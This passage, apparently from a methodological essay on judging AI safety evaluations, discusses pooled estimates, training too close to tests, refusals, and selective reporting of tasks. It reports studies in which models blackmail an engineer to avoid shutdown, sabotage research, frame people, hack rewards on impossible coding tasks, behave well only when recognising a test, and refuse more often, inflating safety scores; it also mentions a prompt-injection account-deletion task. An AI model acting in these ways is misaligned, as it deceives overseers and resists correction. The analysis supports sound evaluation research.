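The prior for τ must also allow for plausible differences in effect between tasks. If an analyst fixed τ at 1 point for the 13 effects, the weight on each task's own result would fall to 0.2, and the loss of 0.3 points on chain-of-thought deception would become an estimated gain of 4.8, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.6 (own calculation). With few tasks, a developer should show the results for several priors on τ, including one that allows a very large spread.

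### One harmful task among helpful ones

Suppose a developer tests an intervention on 53 tasks and estimates its effect on each with a standard error of 4 points. On 52 of them, the observed effects average 6 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The other task tests whether an agent deletes accounts when a retrieved document contains an instruction to do so. The training has made the model 10 points less safe on that task, and the developer observes exactly that loss.

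Taken alone, this task's estimated effect of −10 points is a clear warning, with an interval from −17.8 to −2.2. A hierarchical model fitted to all 53 tasks estimates a mean effect of 5.7 points and a standard deviation between tasks (τ) of 3.7. The model gives the task's own result a weight of 0.45 and the mean the remaining 0.55, which changes the task's estimate to −1.4, with an interval from about −7 to 4. The probability of a loss greater than 5 points falls from 89 per cent to about 10 per cent (own calculations).

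The calculation is correct if the tasks are exchangeable. Among many such tasks with similar true effects, a very bad result is usually partly due to chance. But the gains on the other 52 tasks are poor evidence about account deletion if the harm there has a different cause, such as the trained model having learned to recognise only the usual wording of attacks. The hierarchical model's lower average error across the table then matters little, because its largest error is on the most important task.

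A distribution with heavier tails helps somewhat. With a Student distribution that has three degrees of freedom, a centre of 6 points and a scale of 3, the estimate would be −5.4 instead of −1.4. Adding items to the harmful task helps more. With 16 times as many, the task's standard error would fall to 1 point, and even the normal model would estimate a loss of about 9 points if the mean and spread stayed the same (own calculations).

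Partial pooling is therefore a good way to estimate ordinary effects and predict the effect on a new task, but a poor way to rule out harm on a particular task. A developer should publish the raw and pooled estimates side by side and investigate any task where a loss is significant in the raw estimate but not in the pooled one. For the few tasks that test for catastrophic failures, the developer should base the release decision on each task's own data.

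## How the tasks were chosen and what their scores measure

A hierarchical model can predict the effect on a new task only if that task resembles the ones in the table. The simpler methods rely on the same assumption. Win counts, means and posterior probabilities all describe results on a chosen set of tasks and scoring rules, so they support a claim about safety only if those tasks and rules capture the behaviour that matters.

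We can split the observed effect on task i into three parts:

d_i = g_i + b_i + e_i

Here g_i is the real change in the behaviour that matters, e_i is measurement error, and b_i is a change in the score from some other cause, such as a greater tendency to refuse. Testing on more tasks averages out e_i, but not a b_i that most of the tasks share. Suppose an intervention does nothing useful, b_i is 4 points on each of 53 tasks, and each effect has a standard error of 3 points. The treated model would outscore the untreated one on about 48 tasks, and the interval for the mean would run from 3.2 to 4.8 points (own calculations).

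### Training close to the tests

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In a later Anthropic paper, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training data to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misaligned actions across three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The three gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

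| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the honeypots, with answers that resist the temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets are equally good when judged only by the honeypots. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. In that audit, training on near-copies did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice did best overall.

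The likely reason is that the near-copies share a structure with the tests. In both, an AI agent has a strong goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it. A model can learn to recognise that situation and respond well to it, which improves its score on every test built the same way but on little else. In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. A model can learn much less about the format of the honeypots from these conversations, so the improvement probably comes from something more general.

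For the near-copies, therefore, wins on all three honeypots are one piece of evidence. If the developer had written ten such scenarios and the treated model had won them all, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.002 (own calculation) for what is still a single learned response. Correlations between the tests across other models might not reveal this, because the training itself can create the link. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky, since it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they did train on near-copies, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. (The two models differ in other ways too.)

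OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) shows a gain that shrank as the tests became less like the training data. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and the later training that produces an assistant. OpenAI trained one model on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, a second on the same amount about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. The three models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but their average scores on tests of agents did not differ significantly.

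On all seven chat evaluations, the model with the good documents scored at least as high as the one without documents, so a developer who had trained only those two could have reported no losses. But the model with the bad documents also scored at least as high as the one without on all seven, and it matched the model with the good documents on most of them. The good behaviour described in the documents was therefore probably not what raised the scores. OpenAI suggests that exposure to documents about alignment, good or bad, may have made the subject more salient to the models.

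Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that chat evaluations missed a large difference in how two versions of a model behaved. The models assign crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies give the same answer. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13 per cent. Yet both versions did about equally well in chat evaluations, where they knew and recited the rules and said they preferred them to profit, so adding more chat tasks of this kind would not have revealed the difference.

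The same experiments show how easily tests that stay close to the demonstrations can miss failures. The charter has seven clauses, and another version of the fine-tuning demonstrated only five. Models learned those five fully, with or without midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised the largest model's compliance from 19 to 53 per cent, so it still broke them almost half the time despite near-perfect scores on the demonstrated clauses. Baines and colleagues trained most versions with only one seed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

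Standard tests can miss failures that occur on prompts resembling the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) studied remedies for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. One remedy is to dilute the bad data with harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when the prompt also told it to format its answer as a Python string. A model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip.

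The rule of three does not help here, because it limits the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. The remedies also lowered the rate of bad answers when the cues were present, but they helped much less than results on the standard questions suggested. A developer should therefore include some tests that ask an unrelated question in a prompt with the surface features of the training data.

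### OpenAI's control models

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several other explanations for their 44 wins. One was that the new conversations helped only by adding variety to the training mix. To test this, they trained a control model on the same conversations with a generic reward. None of the control's ten corrected p-values was below 0.75, while the main treated model improved significantly on seven of the same ten evaluations. This is good evidence that the reward mattered. A direct test between the two models would be stronger, because a significant gain for one and a non-significant gain for the other don't show that the gains differ.

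Overlap in subject matter does not seem to explain the gains on the health evaluations. The training included health conversations, but a model trained without any health or science conversations showed similar gains on these evaluations. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on health alone improved from 0.136 to 0.400 on impossible coding and from 0.595 to 0.663 on chain-of-thought deception. Medical conversations contain nothing about cheating on programming tests, so the coding task is much further from this model's training data than the honeypots were from Anthropic's near-copies.

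The tests may still be close to the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests of deception, reward hacking and truthfulness could all depend on one tendency towards honesty, and they regard this as part of their hypothesis. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on the trained traits had an average correlation of only 0.25 with the other alignment evaluations, but 0.85 with an internal factuality test and 0.84 with DeceptionBench. It would be useful to plot each task's gain against its correlation with the trained traits. If the gains disappeared where the correlation was low, the claim should cover only tasks that resemble those traits.

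### Refusals

Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude from the much smaller everyday increase that the model is not simply refusing more everywhere. In relative terms, however, the two increases are almost the same, at 81 and 80 per cent (own calculation). A general increase in the tendency to refuse would produce this pattern if it multiplied the starting rate in each setting by the same factor. The everyday increase also amounts to 12,000 more refusals per million conversations.

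OpenAI rescored 20 tasks using only the items that neither model refused, which conditions the comparison on refusal, something the training changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that social scientists often distort their estimates this way, for instance by dropping observations because of something that happened after the treatment. A comparison is fair when both sides face the same situations, but it may no longer be fair once the treatment influences which situations remain.

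*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) discusses a close parallel. Researchers emailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. The officials answered 64.8 per cent of the emails with Latino names and 70.5 per cent of the others. Among the replies alone, those to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, but the difference was not significant. However, some officials replied to only one kind of name, so the two sets of replies came from different kinds of official. When Coppock counted a missing reply as unfriendly, emails with Latino names were 6.1 points less likely to get a friendly reply, and the difference was significant.

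Jagadeesh and colleagues avoided the crudest version of this error, because both models' scores come from the same items. The filter can still mislead in either direction. Suppose that a baseline answers 100 items, 60 safely and 40 unsafely. The treated model would do the same, except that it refuses in half the cases where it would otherwise have answered unsafely. That leaves 80 items that neither model refused, and the treated model answers 60 of them safely, or 75 per cent. The baseline's score on those 80 depends on why it fails (own calculations):

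- If chance decides which items it fails, it is still safe on 60 per cent of them. The filtered comparison shows a gain of 15 points, all of it due to refusals.
- If both models fail on the same 40 items, the filter removes 20 of the baseline's failures. Its score rises to 75 per cent, and the filtered comparison shows no gain, even if refusing those items was the right thing to do.

Coppock's solution of redefining the outcome works here too. For the 13 effects, we can give every refusal a fixed score and combine it with the published scores on the items that were answered. Our calculated results are rough because they assume that each model did as well on the items only it answered as on the items both models answered.

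| How refusals count | Tasks won | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 12 of 13 | 6.1 points |
| As full successes | 13 of 13 | 8.3 points |
| As failures | 7 of 13 | 0.5 points |

The last row counts refusals as failures. This is too harsh, since refusing is sometimes the best response, but it is useful because it gives the treated model no credit for refusing. Six gains of more than 4 points remain under this test. On impossible coding, refusals fell from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent while the score rose by 21.8 points, so refusals can't explain that gain. They might explain the gains on Model Spec compliance and emotional reliance, both of which become losses under this test. A developer should decide for each task, before testing, whether a refusal is a good answer.

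### Recognising a test

A model may also score higher because it has become better at recognising tests and behaves well only when it detects one. OpenAI has acknowledged elsewhere that such awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for this awareness in the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, whose prompts lack the artificial features of a benchmark. The treated model won 14 of the 16, which gives a p-value of 0.004 in a sign test if the tasks are independent (own calculation). Test recognition is therefore unlikely to account for all the wins.

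The size of the gains is less reassuring. They averaged only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tasks. The model's awareness of being tested could explain the difference, but the baseline may also have had little room to improve, if ordinary users rarely create situations in which it misbehaves. A developer could separate these explanations by rewriting the same prompts to look more or less like a test and checking whether the gain changes.

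A simpler check is to count how often each model mentions being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, did this for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, which did not often say it was convinced it was in a safety evaluation. If the treated model mentioned tests much more often than the baseline, we should trust its gains less. Finding no such increase is weaker evidence that the gains are real, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

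Realistic prompts also help with coverage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that standard suites may not cover all the uses that could provoke misbehaviour in a new model. It recommends simulated deployment for estimating how often misbehaviour will occur, and traditional tests for rare, extreme situations. A table of safety results needs both kinds of test, with a separate average for each.

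### Capability and scoring rules

OpenAI's treated model gained 4.7 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 7.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Both gains were significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues present them as evidence that the training did no damage, but greater capability could also explain the safety results. A more capable model may give better medical answers and make fewer factual errors without having become more honest. It is odd that training on conversations about beneficial traits improved software engineering. This training run may have happened to turn out well in general, in which case some of the safety gains may be luck too.

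Capability doesn't always raise safety scores, however. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and measured each model's knowledge. More knowledgeable models completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge was almost unrelated to resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). When they added newer models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose to 0.34. A developer therefore can't correct for capability by subtracting the same amount from every task's score. It is better to compare the treated model with a baseline checkpoint of about the same capability, if one exists.

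Some of the scoring rules reward things other than safety. AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, scores how much of the task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The highest safety score among 18 models went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did badly on the two other benchmarks in the comparison. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe gets

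F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the cases are unsafe, so a model that labels every case unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. An intervention that only made a model more likely to label cases unsafe could therefore raise its score. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting both the rate at which safe cases are labeled unsafe and the rate at which unsafe cases are labeled safe.

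Two measurements of the same behaviour can give different results. In OpenAI's check on refusals, the treated model gained 21.8 points on impossible coding but only 0.2 on anti-scheming. A separate check used tests of the same two behaviours to see whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour. In that check, the rate of misaligned behaviour was about the same for both models on impossible coding (49.7 and 47.3 per cent) but fell from 68.0 to 39.4 per cent on anti-scheming. The items and scoring may differ between the two checks, but a reader who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about which behaviour had changed.

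### Choosing tasks after seeing the results

Every calculation so far also assumes that no task is in the table because of its result. Suppose that a developer tests a useless intervention on 30 independent tasks, each as likely to be a win as a loss, and then reports the best 15. The number of wins W in the full set follows a binomial distribution, and the report will show W wins or 15, whichever is smaller. Twelve wins of 15 are enough for significance, with a two-sided p-value of 0.035. The chance of being able to report at least 12 is

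P(W ≥ 12) = 1 − P(W ≤ 11) = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

The developer can report 15 wins out of 15 with probability 0.57, and the sign test gives that result a p-value of 0.00006. If the effects vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the selected tasks will show a mean gain of about 4 points (own calculations).

Less drastic selection also does harm. With all 30 tasks in the table, the useless intervention appears significantly better about 2 per cent of the time. If the developer excludes five of the losses, this rises to 18 per cent (own calculation). A developer can usually find a plausible reason to exclude a task, such as a broken grader or ambiguous items, and may look for one only where the result is disappointing.

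Real data can mislead in the same way. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately bad method that discards the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. It beat the standard method on all 20 data sets reported, and the numbers were accurate, but the data sets had been chosen to make it look good. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two well-known algorithms on 66 data sets and showed that selective reporting could make the worse one look better.

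*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) recommends fixing such choices before the study begins. If developers publish the list of tasks, the scoring rules and the grounds for excluding a task in advance, they can't choose these based on the results. Readers can then see if a task is missing and ask why.

For a study without such a list, we can calculate how many unreported losses would overturn the result. If the 53 tasks in OpenAI's study were independent, about 18 more losses would make its 44 wins no longer significant. With the correlation of 0.107 between tasks, about four would be enough (own calculations). OpenAI's paper describes ten health evaluations as "retained" ones for which both models had results at a particular training step. This leaves open how many others there were, though nothing suggests that OpenAI hid any losses.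 Missing results don't bias the result if the reason they are missing is unrelated to the scores, so stating how many are missing and why would settle the question.

A list of tasks fixed in advance can still be unrepresentative, because the developer can fill it with near-copies of the training data or with tasks on which earlier versions of the intervention did well. Reusing the list also makes it a weaker test. If the developer tries one training recipe after another and keeps whatever improves the scores, the recipe gradually becomes fitted to the tasks, even though the model never trains on them. Some of the tasks should therefore come from people outside the project, who keep them secret until the final model is ready and then use them once.
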